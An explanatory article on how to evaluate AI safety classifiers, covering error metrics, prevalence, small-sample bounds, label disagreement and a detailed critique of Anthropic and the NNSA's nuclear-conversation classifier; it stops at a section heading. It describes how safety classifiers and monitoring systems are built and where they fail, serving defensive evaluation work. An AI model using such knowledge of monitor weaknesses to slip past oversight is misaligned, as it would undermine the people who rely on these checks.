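# How to evaluate AI safety classifiers: domain test sets, versioning and measurement in deployment

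## What does a safety classifier do, and which numbers describe it?

A safety classifier automatically labels a piece of text, or a whole exchange with an AI system, as allowed or disallowed under a safety policy. The policy is a set of written rules for what the classifier should flag, such as instructions for building a weapon or encouragement of self-harm. Companies run classifiers alongside the model that answers the user. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that training a model to refuse harmful requests does not yet work reliably enough on its own.

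Early safety classifiers came from the moderation of online comments. According to *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a team at Meta built a new classifier because the older services did not separate what a user asks from what an AI system answers, and because each enforced one fixed policy that customers could not change.

A classifier can miss an input that breaks the policy or flag a harmless one, and reducing one error usually increases the other. For example, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but accepted that because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

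### Where classifiers sit and what a flag triggers

An input classifier checks the prompt before the main model answers, which saves the compute needed to generate an answer that nobody will see. An output classifier checks the answer, so it can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking request. Some products screen only the prompt or only the answer, and a single classifier can score both in one call, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out.

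An exchange classifier judges the response in the context of the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the response in small batches while the main model is still generating it, each time with the conversation so far as context. This used about 50% more computation than the separate input and output classifiers it replaced.

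Classifiers can also support later review. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to its moderation service, suggests using the results to fill queues for human reviewers or to intervene with accounts that submit flagged content. It advises developers to treat scores as signals rather than automatic blocking decisions, partly because a good refusal can be flagged when it discusses the harmful subject.

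A classifier's input may include far more than the words a user typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* tells users that the company's checks also cover files, memory, web search results and content from connected services, so an attached document can trigger a flag.

What happens after a classifier flags a request depends on the product and the subject. On Claude Opus 5.5, flagged requests in virology or toxicology fall back to a less capable model, Opus 5, which answers instead. Flagged requests for offensive hacking fall back to Opus 4.8. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, with no fallback. It can also block a response partway through.

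A classifier stopping a response is different from the main model choosing to decline, although the two can look alike from outside. Anthropic explains in its billing guide for Fable 5 that developers see the same "refusal" stop reason for both, and that a separate field identifies the classifier responsible. A tester who counts refusals without checking that field is measuring the model and the classifier together.

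### Four kinds of classifier

Moderation services run on a provider's servers, and developers reach them over the internet. OpenAI's service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories, plus one overall flag. In an example from its guide, the service flags a frame from a war film for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38.

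A guard model is a language model trained to act as a safety classifier alongside another model. Llama Guard receives the policy and the conversation and writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. The score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as that word.

Anyone can also instruct a general language model to classify. Kramár and colleagues treat each pairing of a prompt with a model as one classifier, whose written answer is already the verdict. A score is available only if the provider reveals the probabilities behind the answer. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) derived scores from the probabilities of the two permitted answers, but could not do so for GPT-5.4-mini because OpenAI's interface does not provide them.

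An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal states of the model it monitors. The model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each list by a set of learned weights, averages the results over all tokens, and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. Since the model computes those numbers anyway, the probe adds very little compute. Kramár and colleagues estimate that theirs uses less than 1/10,000 of the compute of prompted language models with comparable accuracy. Developers also combine different kinds of classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

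### The thing under test is a bundle

A guard model's verdict depends on the policy, the prompt, the threshold (the score above which the classifier flags an input) and the format of the input, as well as on the model itself. A test therefore measures all of these together, and changing any of them produces a different classifier with its own error rates.

Inan and colleagues showed that Llama Guard's score depends on the policy text it is given. They ran the same model on a test set that OpenAI had labelled under its own rules. With Llama Guard's original policy, average precision (a summary score, defined below, where higher is better) was 0.837. It rose to 0.847 when they substituted OpenAI's categories, and to 0.872 when they added descriptions and a few examples. Even text with no bearing on the rules can change verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a test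 where adding version numbers and committee notes to a policy flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the model, mostly from safe to unsafe.

Changing the wording of the prompt has shifted results even more. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge model, Sonnet, with twelve versions of its grading prompt. Depending on the version, Sonnet judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses to be harmful. Much of the variation came from rephrasing the prompt without changing its structure. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their detection prompt and found no significant improvement, so rewording may change a classifier's results, but it is not a dependable way to improve them.

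A guard model with three labels shows the effect of the threshold most clearly. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and lets the user choose whether "controversial" counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, the largest version reaches an F1 (defined below, and given here on a scale from 0 to 100) of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another test set, strict mode scores higher, with 91.4 compared to 76.0 in loose mode.

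The headline average of 90.0 on English prompts is based on the model's better mode for each test set, which can be chosen only after seeing the results. With the same mode on every test set, the model averages 86.2 or 86.3, depending on the mode. PolyGuard, a competitor with only one mode, averages 87.0 in the same comparison. The model therefore ranks above PolyGuard only when its mode is chosen separately for each test set, but a deployer would have to fix the mode in advance.

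Evaluations can differ in input format, which is easy to overlook. Cunningham and colleagues applied a prompt classifier to whole exchanges without special retraining. Artificial Analysis scored only prompts, and left the response slot empty in guard model templates that had one. Its figures therefore do not show how well those models screen responses.

Artificial Analysis did publish every prompt and policy it used, which matters because it had written several of them. Its score for gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that takes its policy at run time, belongs jointly to OpenAI's model and Artificial Analysis' policy. (NVIDIA, whose own guard models were in the comparison, was a partner in the work; Artificial Analysis states that it conducted the analysis independently.)

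A product can keep its name while most of the bundle changes. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement includes no figure for how often.

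### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Once the bundle is fixed, the basic measures all come from four counts. Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs, of which 100 break the policy and 900 are harmless, and the classifier flags every input that scores above 0.5.

| | Breaks the policy | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 |

If the threshold rises to 0.8, the classifier flags fewer inputs of both kinds: 60 of those that break the policy and 9 of the harmless ones.

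| Measure | Definition | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of policy-breaking inputs that the classifier flags | 80/100 = 80% | 60/100 = 60% |
| False positive rate | share of harmless inputs that it flags | 45/900 = 5% | 9/900 = 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged inputs that really break the policy | 80/125 = 64% | 60/69 = 87% |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 935/1,000 = 93.5% | 951/1,000 = 95.1% |
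| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Some papers report specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either is low. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of inputs that break the policy.

In this example, the number of missed inputs doubled from 20 to 40, but accuracy went up and F1 stayed the same, so someone who saw only those two figures would conclude that the change was harmless or even an improvement. Whether it was an improvement depends on how the classifier is used, which neither figure takes into account. Missing 20 more inputs to spare 36 harmless users an interruption might be a good trade in a consumer chat product, but probably not in a clinical tool.

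Real classifiers with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven safety test sets, roughly half harmful and half benign, and ran a range of models on them. Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-mini had similar accuracy, at 82.7% and 84.7%. But Gemma flagged 27.2% of the harmless items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% and missed 24.9%. A deployer who replaced Gemma with GPT-4.1-mini based on accuracy would get roughly a fifth of the false positives and more than three times the misses.

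Choosing a threshold requires deciding how much each kind of error matters, and some developers publish their choices. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones (here, legitimate questions about computer security). Cunningham and colleagues instead fixed the refusal rate first, setting the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then measured how much protection the classifier gave at that threshold.

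### Measures that cover every threshold

The area under the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve is a common measure that summarises performance across all thresholds, so evaluators don't have to choose one. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen policy-breaking input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

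Average precision is nearly the same as the area under the precision-recall curve, and many papers use the names interchangeably. Average precision is the mean of the precision values calculated at each policy-breaking input, with all inputs sorted from highest to lowest score. Each value covers that input and everything ranked above it.

Adding harmless inputs to a test set can change the ROC area without changing average precision. In a small example, two policy-breaking inputs score 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The policy-breaking input scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the ROC area is 0.67. Average precision is the mean of 1/2 and 2/3, or 0.58. Adding five harmless inputs that each score 0.05 raises the ROC area to 14/16, or 0.88, but leaves average precision unchanged. A test author can therefore raise the ROC area by padding the set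 with harmless material that no classifier would flag.

The ROC area does not depend on prevalence. It also gives equal weight to every false positive rate, although only the far left of the curve matters for a product that can tolerate one false positive per thousand harmless inputs. Average precision is unaffected by harmless inputs that rank below every policy-breaking one. It changes with prevalence, so values are not comparable between test sets with different proportions of policy-breaking inputs. It also requires scores, and Inan and colleagues could not compute it for GPT-4 or Microsoft's moderation service because neither supplied probabilities.

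Neither measure depends on the threshold in use. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists areas under the precision-recall curve for its moderation model, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A developer cannot use these figures to work out what share of threats the service's own flag catches, or how many harmless messages it flags.

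Both also depend only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their size. A classifier is calibrated if, among inputs that score about 0.8, about 80% break the policy. A well-calibrated classifier can still give poor verdicts. Of the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but missed 54% of the harmful items. When Hu rescaled the scores of the six general-purpose models, calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but no verdict changed.

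A reader may want to learn from any of these numbers whether the classifier suits a particular product, whether someone else can repeat the measurement on the same classifier, or whether the result holds in use.

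## What does a claim such as "96% accurate" tell you?

In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that oversees the country's nuclear stockpile, announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports 96% accuracy in preliminary testing but does not give the recall, the false positive rate or the number of test prompts. Readers cannot work out from the 96% figure what share of the classifier's flags would be correct in use, because that share depends on recall and the false positive rate separately, and on how rare harmful conversations are.

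### Precision when harm is rare

A classifier with high recall can still be wrong about most of the inputs it flags. To calculate precision from recall, you also need the false positive rate and the prevalence of unsafe inputs.

Take a batch of N inputs. It contains N × prevalence harmful inputs, and the classifier flags a share of these equal to its recall. It also contains N × (1 − prevalence) harmless inputs, and the classifier flags a share of these equal to its false positive rate. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

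precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a product handles one million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 95%. The result depends heavily on the false positive rate.

| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 9,999 | 500 |
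| Precision | 0.9% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.95% |

At a 1% false positive rate, a reviewer would have to read about 106 flagged exchanges to find each harmful one. Better recall would barely help, because precision would still be just under 1% even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 harmless exchanges.

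The flag rate also limits precision. Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a refusal rate of 0.1%. A classifier that flagged that share of this imaginary product's traffic would flag 1,000 exchanges. Only 100 exchanges in all the traffic are harmful, so at most 10% of the flags could be correct.

A classifier with low precision can still be worth using. In a million exchanges, 10,000 false flags may be acceptable if each flag only triggers a second automatic check, but probably not if each one leads to a refused answer or a report to a human investigator.

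Accuracy doesn't show any of this. Both versions of the classifier are at least 99% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would score higher than either, at 99.99%, because it would be wrong only about the 100 harmful exchanges.

### The test set's mix changes accuracy and F1

Accuracy is a weighted average of two rates, recall and the share of harmless inputs that the classifier correctly passes. The weights come from the test set:

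accuracy = recall × prevalence + (1 − false positive rate) × (1 − prevalence)

At its lower threshold, the classifier in the previous section's example had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. In the next table, those two rates stay fixed and only the share of harmful inputs in the test set changes.

| Share of test set that is harmful | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 99.3% | 0.89 |
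| 50% | 87.5% | 94.1% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 64.0% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 13.9% | 0.24 |

Accuracy rises down the table while F1 falls sharply, although the classifier behaves identically in every row. An F1 of 0.86 in one paper and 0.71 in another could therefore come from the same classifier on two test sets.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls a measure "prevalence invariant" if it stays the same when a test set gains more inputs of one class and the classifier's error rates within each class do not change. Macro recall has this property, but accuracy and macro F1, a common variant that averages the F1 of each class, do not. With two classes, macro recall is the average of recall and the share of harmless inputs correctly passed, so it is 87.5% in every row above. It also equals the accuracy the classifier would have on a set with equal numbers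 of harmful and harmless inputs.

Macro recall is therefore fairer than accuracy for comparing results across test sets, but it gives equal weight to the rate of missed threats and the rate of false alarms, which few deployers would choose. Reporting recall and the false positive rate separately is more useful, because a deployer can put both into the precision formula with an estimate of how prevalent harmful inputs are in its own traffic. The result is reliable only if the harmful and harmless inputs it receives resemble those in the test.

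### How Anthropic and the NNSA tested their classifier

The NNSA was studying Anthropic's models before the classifier existed. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency's experts had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024 by trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

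After a year of this work, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish possible weapons development from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's longer post on the project, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company to see it. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then built the classifier from the list.

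Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign, which it generated from example prompts provided by the NNSA. It sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier in response to the agency's comments and repeated the process.

Synthetic prompts solved a secrecy problem, since the NNSA could not release classified material and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. In FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, an Anthropic spokesperson gives privacy as the reason for generating prompts instead of taking them from users. Few outside the government could have judged the labels as well as the NNSA, so its involvement strengthens the test.

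The procedure also has two weaknesses as a measurement. The NNSA supplied both the indicators used for the classifier and the examples used for the test, so both could miss the same type of dangerous question. Repeated refinement also tends to make results look better if the same or similar prompts stay in the test. Anthropic does not say whether its published figures come from prompts it wrote after the last refinement.

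Those figures are a detection rate (recall) of 94.8%, no false positives, and 96.2% of labels correct overall. The short announcement leaves out recall and the false positive rate, which even a careful reader can mix up. Axios had to correct its story *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, which first reported that the classifier mislabelled benign conversations as harmful, when in fact it had labelled 5.2% of the harmful ones as benign. In the imaginary million exchanges above, 5.2% of the harmful exchanges is about five, while 5.2% of the harmless ones is about 52,000.

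You can also use the three percentages to work out what share of the test prompts were concerning, which Anthropic did not publish. With no false positives, every error was a missed concerning prompt. The same errors made up 3.8% of all prompts (100 − 96.2) and 5.2% of concerning prompts (100 − 94.8), so concerning prompts were 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or about 73%, of the test set. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true share could be from about 71% to 75%.

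The 96% figure is therefore largely a result of that mix. A classifier with the same recall and no false positives would be 97.4% accurate on a test set split evenly between concerning and benign prompts, and 99.9995% accurate if 1 in 10,000 prompts were concerning. Using mostly concerning prompts is sensible for measuring recall, but it leaves few benign prompts for measuring false positives, the error that matters most for precision when harm is rare.

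### How much does a result of no false positives rule out?

Because the test produced no false positives, Anthropic concludes that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The strength of this evidence depends on how many benign prompts the test included.

Medicine uses the "rule of three" when an event has not occurred in n cases. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is then about 3/n, provided that n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

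*Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) gives a short derivation. If each of n cases independently has a probability p of going wrong, the probability that none goes wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

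To apply the rule here, we need the number of benign prompts. FedScoop reports that Anthropic developed more than 300 synthetic prompts, though it does not tie that number to the test round behind the published percentages. If the round had 300 prompts and 27% were benign, there were about 81 benign prompts. The rule then gives an upper limit of 3/81, or 3.7%. (Exactly 300 prompts cannot reproduce the rounded percentages, but a set of 315 can, with 12 misses among 230 concerning prompts. That would leave 85 benign prompts and an upper limit of 3.5%.)

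A false positive rate of 3.7% is compatible with the test result, but the result does not make that rate likely. A classifier with a false positive rate of 1% would get all 81 benign prompts right about 44% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05% would do so about 96% of the time. The test could not reliably distinguish the two classifiers in the first table, although one would wrongly flag 20 times as many benign prompts as the other.

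At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a classifier with a recall of 94.8% and a false positive rate of 3.7% would produce about 95 correct flags and 37,000 false ones per million exchanges. About one flag in 390 would be correct, a precision of roughly 0.26%. The published test is compatible with that false positive rate, but also with a rate of zero, which would make precision 100%.

Most of the inputs to this calculation are not published measurements:

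| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94.8% | Anthropic's test result |
| Share of test prompts that were benign | 27% | Calculated from rounded percentages |
| Number of test prompts | 300 | Assumed, in line with FedScoop's "more than 300" |
| False positive rate | 3.7% | Upper limit from the rule of three |
| Prevalence | 1 in 10,000 | Chosen for illustration |

If the test round had 600 prompts, the upper limit would halve to about 1.9%. Prevalence also depends on which conversations we count. Most conversations with Claude have nothing to do with nuclear technology, and the classifier would presumably flag far fewer than 3.7% of them. If we count only conversations on nuclear subjects, 3.7% is a more plausible worst case, but a larger share of those conversations may be harmful. If 1 in 100 were harmful, precision would be about 20%.

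The 0.26% is deliberately pessimistic. If recall were also set at its lower limit, it would be a mistake to call the result a 95% bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several probabilities obtained from the rule of three compounds the pessimism beyond the stated 5% level.

The usual error bars would not have shown the problem, because they have no width when a test finds no errors. They are calculated from the standard error, which is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed error rate and n is the number of test questions. When p is zero, the standard error is also zero, and the result appears certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticise this practice in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, because it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), a result about large samples. They simulated thousands of small tests of models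 whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions per test, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson score interval, which remains usable when a classifier makes no errors, or a simple Bayesian interval. For no false positives in 81 prompts, the Wilson interval for the false positive rate runs from 0 to about 4.5%. This is slightly wider than the rule of three suggests, because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side. For 12 misses among 230 concerning prompts, the Wilson interval for recall runs from about 91% to 97%. The test therefore estimates recall fairly precisely, but a false positive rate of several per cent remains plausible.

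All of these methods treat the prompts as independent. But Anthropic generated its prompts from the NNSA's examples, and variations on one example are likely to succeed or fail together. If they do, the 81 benign prompts contain less information than 81 unrelated ones would, and the true upper limit is higher. The standard correction to error bars for grouped questions is calculated from the differences between individual results and their average, so when every result is the same, the corrected error is also zero.

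A convincing test would need many more benign prompts. If the classifier flagged none of them, 300 independent prompts would bring the upper limit on the false positive rate down to 1%, and 6,000 would bring it down to 0.05%. To show that at least half of the flags would be right at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, Anthropic would need about 32,000 benign prompts with no false positives. It would be feasible to generate that many, but probably not to have government specialists check them all.

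### What happened on real traffic

Anthropic also ran the classifier on some real Claude traffic, as an experimental addition to its monitoring. It says the classifier performed well there, but doesn't give the number of flags or any error rates. It describes one group of false flags and one group of correct ones.

When events in the Middle East drew public attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic attributes such errors to ambiguous cases in real conversations, which are hard to capture in synthetic data. The prompts used to test the classifier were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges.

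The rule of three allows for chance in sampling, but it assumes that the sample comes from the same population as the inputs the classifier will receive. Adding thousands of clear-cut prompts would have lowered the calculated limit without showing how the classifier handles an anxious conversation about a current conflict. A news event can also lower precision without any change in the classifier, because it increases the number of harmless conversations that mention nuclear weapons.

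Anthropic corrected the false flags in a second step, using a system that reviews several flagged conversations together. The added context showed that the conversations were harmless discussions of current events. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes the method, which Anthropic first used to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer. A language model condenses each prompt and response into a summary of a few hundred tokens. It then summarises hundreds of these together, usually all from one user, assigns a level of harm and cites specific interactions for a human reviewer to check.

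Reviewing conversations together can help because a question about warheads is ambiguous on its own but much less so among a series of questions about the day's headlines. It can also expose harm that isn't visible in any single exchange. Sumers and colleagues give the example of clicking a button on a website, which could be routine software testing or part of an operation that defrauds advertisers.

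An example with invented rates illustrates how much a second step could contribute. The classifier with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% produced 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. If the second step cleared 99% of the false flags and kept 95% of the correct ones, about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain, and precision would rise from 0.9% to 47%. Recall would fall from 95% to 90%, because the second step would wrongly clear a few harmful exchanges and, if it receives only flagged conversations, could not recover any that the classifier missed. Anthropic has not published either rate for its nuclear monitoring, so the actual gain is unknown.

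Sumers and colleagues' evidence for the method is about the quality of its summaries. Human raters compared summaries of individual computer-use interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to determine harm. This figure does not measure the same thing as the nuclear classifier's 96%, because a summary can be accurate even if the system then draws the wrong conclusion from it. The team also compared the system's harm ratings with human judgements, but reports no precision or recall. The reviewers had read the system's summary before making those judgements, which may have made them more likely to agree with the system.

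The correct flags were on deliberately concerning prompts that Anthropic's own red-teamers sent to Claude as part of their routine work. The red-teamers did not know the classifier was running, so they could not have tailored their prompts to it, which makes this better evidence than a staged demonstration. The flags also show that the classifier worked as part of the live system.

It does not provide a recall figure, however. Anthropic does not say how many concerning prompts the red-teamers sent or whether the classifier missed any. Estimating recall on live traffic would require checking conversations the classifier did not flag. Professional testers who write deliberately concerning prompts may also be easier to catch than someone trying to disguise a weapons project as coursework.

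### Does Claude have anything dangerous to reveal?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and rejects the premise of the project. According to the institute, she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it cannot reveal them and the classifier serves no purpose.

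Her objection would apply even if the classifier were 100% accurate, because accuracy only measures agreement with labels. A prompt can match the NNSA's indicators perfectly even when Claude's answer would contain nothing that isn't in a public textbook.

One possible reply is that a model might help a weapons project without knowing any secrets, by explaining and combining published physics and engineering. Anthropic makes the related point that the physics behind reactors can also serve weapons development. Another possible reply is that a classifier that identifies people trying to build a weapon could be useful even if the model has little to offer them. Anthropic uses this classifier as part of its system for identifying misuse, so identifying such people may be its more important purpose.

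Khlaaf does see a danger in models that hold sensitive information. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) warn in *Fission for Algorithms* that proposals to use language models to draft licensing documents for nuclear plants would create a new risk of weapons proliferation, because the models would need to be given sensitive nuclear data. Her criticism of the classifier therefore depends on whether Claude holds such information. The NNSA's year of red-teaming should have produced direct evidence on that question, but Anthropic's account of the project does not include the agency's findings.

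## Who decides the correct label?

All the measures above count a verdict as correct when it matches the label in the test set. The labellers applied rules, written or unwritten, about what counts as harmful. A high score shows that the classifier's verdicts fit those rules as the labellers understood them, but the rules may not suit a particular product.

### Three reasons a verdict can differ from its label

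When a classifier's verdict disagrees with the label, the classifier may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or each may be right under a different policy. The usual metrics count all three cases as classifier errors.

In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani (2026) give an example of a classifier that was probably wrong. They tested classifiers for Mozilla.ai, a developer of open-source AI tools, on answers that chatbots gave to asylum seekers. One user asked whether to unlock a phone for the authorities in Croatia, and mentioned plans to buy a new phone and open new accounts. GPT-5-nano, as the classifier, flagged the chatbot's answer as describing ways to evade law enforcement. Pakzad and Nissani cite this as a case where the classifier struggled to separate the user's words from the answer it was judging.

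Researchers find wrong labels when they reread a test set. For *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) collected new labels for 1,983 Wikipedia comments from a public competition on toxic language, mostly from five annotators per comment. They examined 60 comments that three annotators had called toxic and two had not. In 46, the disagreement involved a matter of judgement, such as whether calling someone's edits "ridiculous" insults the person. But seven were clearly insults or incitement, and four were clearly not toxic. A majority vote would give those four the wrong label, and a classifier that correctly labelled them non-toxic would be marked wrong.

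Public test sets often follow different policies. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit that compared labels from several test sets with one combined policy and reversed some that conflicted with it. The paper does not present the reversals as proof that the original labels were wrong. Test sets also differ in what they label. Some label a prompt alone, and others label a question with its answer. Some record whether an attack made a model comply, which is different from whether the text breaks a content rule.

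A score cannot separate these three causes. Someone has to reread the disputed items with the policy at hand.

### One exchange, two correct verdicts

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have fled their country and need a copy of their birth certificate, and the chatbot advises them to contact their country's embassy. A general-purpose chatbot's policy might cover violence, weapons and self-harm but have no rule against this advice, so its classifier would be correct to pass the exchange. A refugee charity's classifier should flag the same exchange if the charity's policy forbids sending asylum seekers to the authorities they fled. Pakzad and Nissani give embassy referrals as their example of advice that looks benign under a generic policy but could expose a political asylum seeker to arrest or deportation.

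The effect on scores can be large. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 exchanges, of which 100 break the general policy. The charity's policy adds the embassy rule to the general rules, and another 45 exchanges break that rule. Each operator's classifier applies that operator's policy perfectly.

| Classifier follows | Labels follow | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
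| General policy | General policy | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| General policy | Charity's policy | 100/145 = 69% | 0% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Charity's policy | Charity's policy | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Charity's policy | General policy | 100% | 45/900 = 5% | 100/145 = 69% | 0.82 |

The general classifier seems to miss almost a third of harmful exchanges when it is scored against the charity's labels, and the charity's classifier seems to flag too much when it is scored against the other operator's labels. Neither classifier is making mistakes, so a more capable model would not improve either score. Each operator needs labels that follow its own policies.

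### Rules or opinions?

Labels also depend on what the annotators were told to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, where annotators apply detailed rules and set their own views aside, from descriptive annotation, where they record their own judgement. A descriptive dataset works like a survey of opinions.

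Röttger and colleagues showed the difference in an experiment with 60 annotators, whom they divided at random into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

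| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed rules | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement was 73.9%, but the published figures imply that chance alone would produce about 67%, because one label was much more common than the other. Giving annotators the short definition did no better than asking for their personal views. Annotators given only a sentence or two per category may therefore be recording their own opinions, even if the test's author believes they are applying a policy.

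Low kappa means different things under the two approaches. With prescriptive labels, it means that the annotators misapplied the rules or the rules were unclear, and either problem needs fixing. With descriptive labels, it may simply mean that people hold different views, but it can also come from carelessness, and kappa alone can't show which. Pachinger and colleagues, who took the descriptive approach, report a value of 0.57 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. That is below the 0.667 that researchers usually require of prescriptive labels, but the team's reading of the 60 close votes suggests that most of the disagreement in such cases was genuine.

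The main argument for descriptive labels is that a single verdict doesn't show whose opinion it represents. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A small panel can easily miss such differences, but large panels are expensive. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that gathered toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

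Prescriptive labels suit an operator that has to enforce one policy consistently. The written rules also let outsiders see and dispute the choices behind the labels. But whoever chooses the rules may not consult the people most affected by them, and no set of rules covers every case. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021. Applying some rules requires specialist knowledge, so test sets in fields such as medicine may use expert annotators.

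Prescriptive labels are usually better for testing a safety classifier, because the test is meant to measure whether the classifier applies the operator's policy. High agreement among the annotators then shows that they understood the rules the same way, but not that the rules are good, since annotators can apply a bad rule consistently. Descriptive labels are more useful earlier, when the operator is deciding what the policy should be.

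### Perspective API's definition did not match its labels

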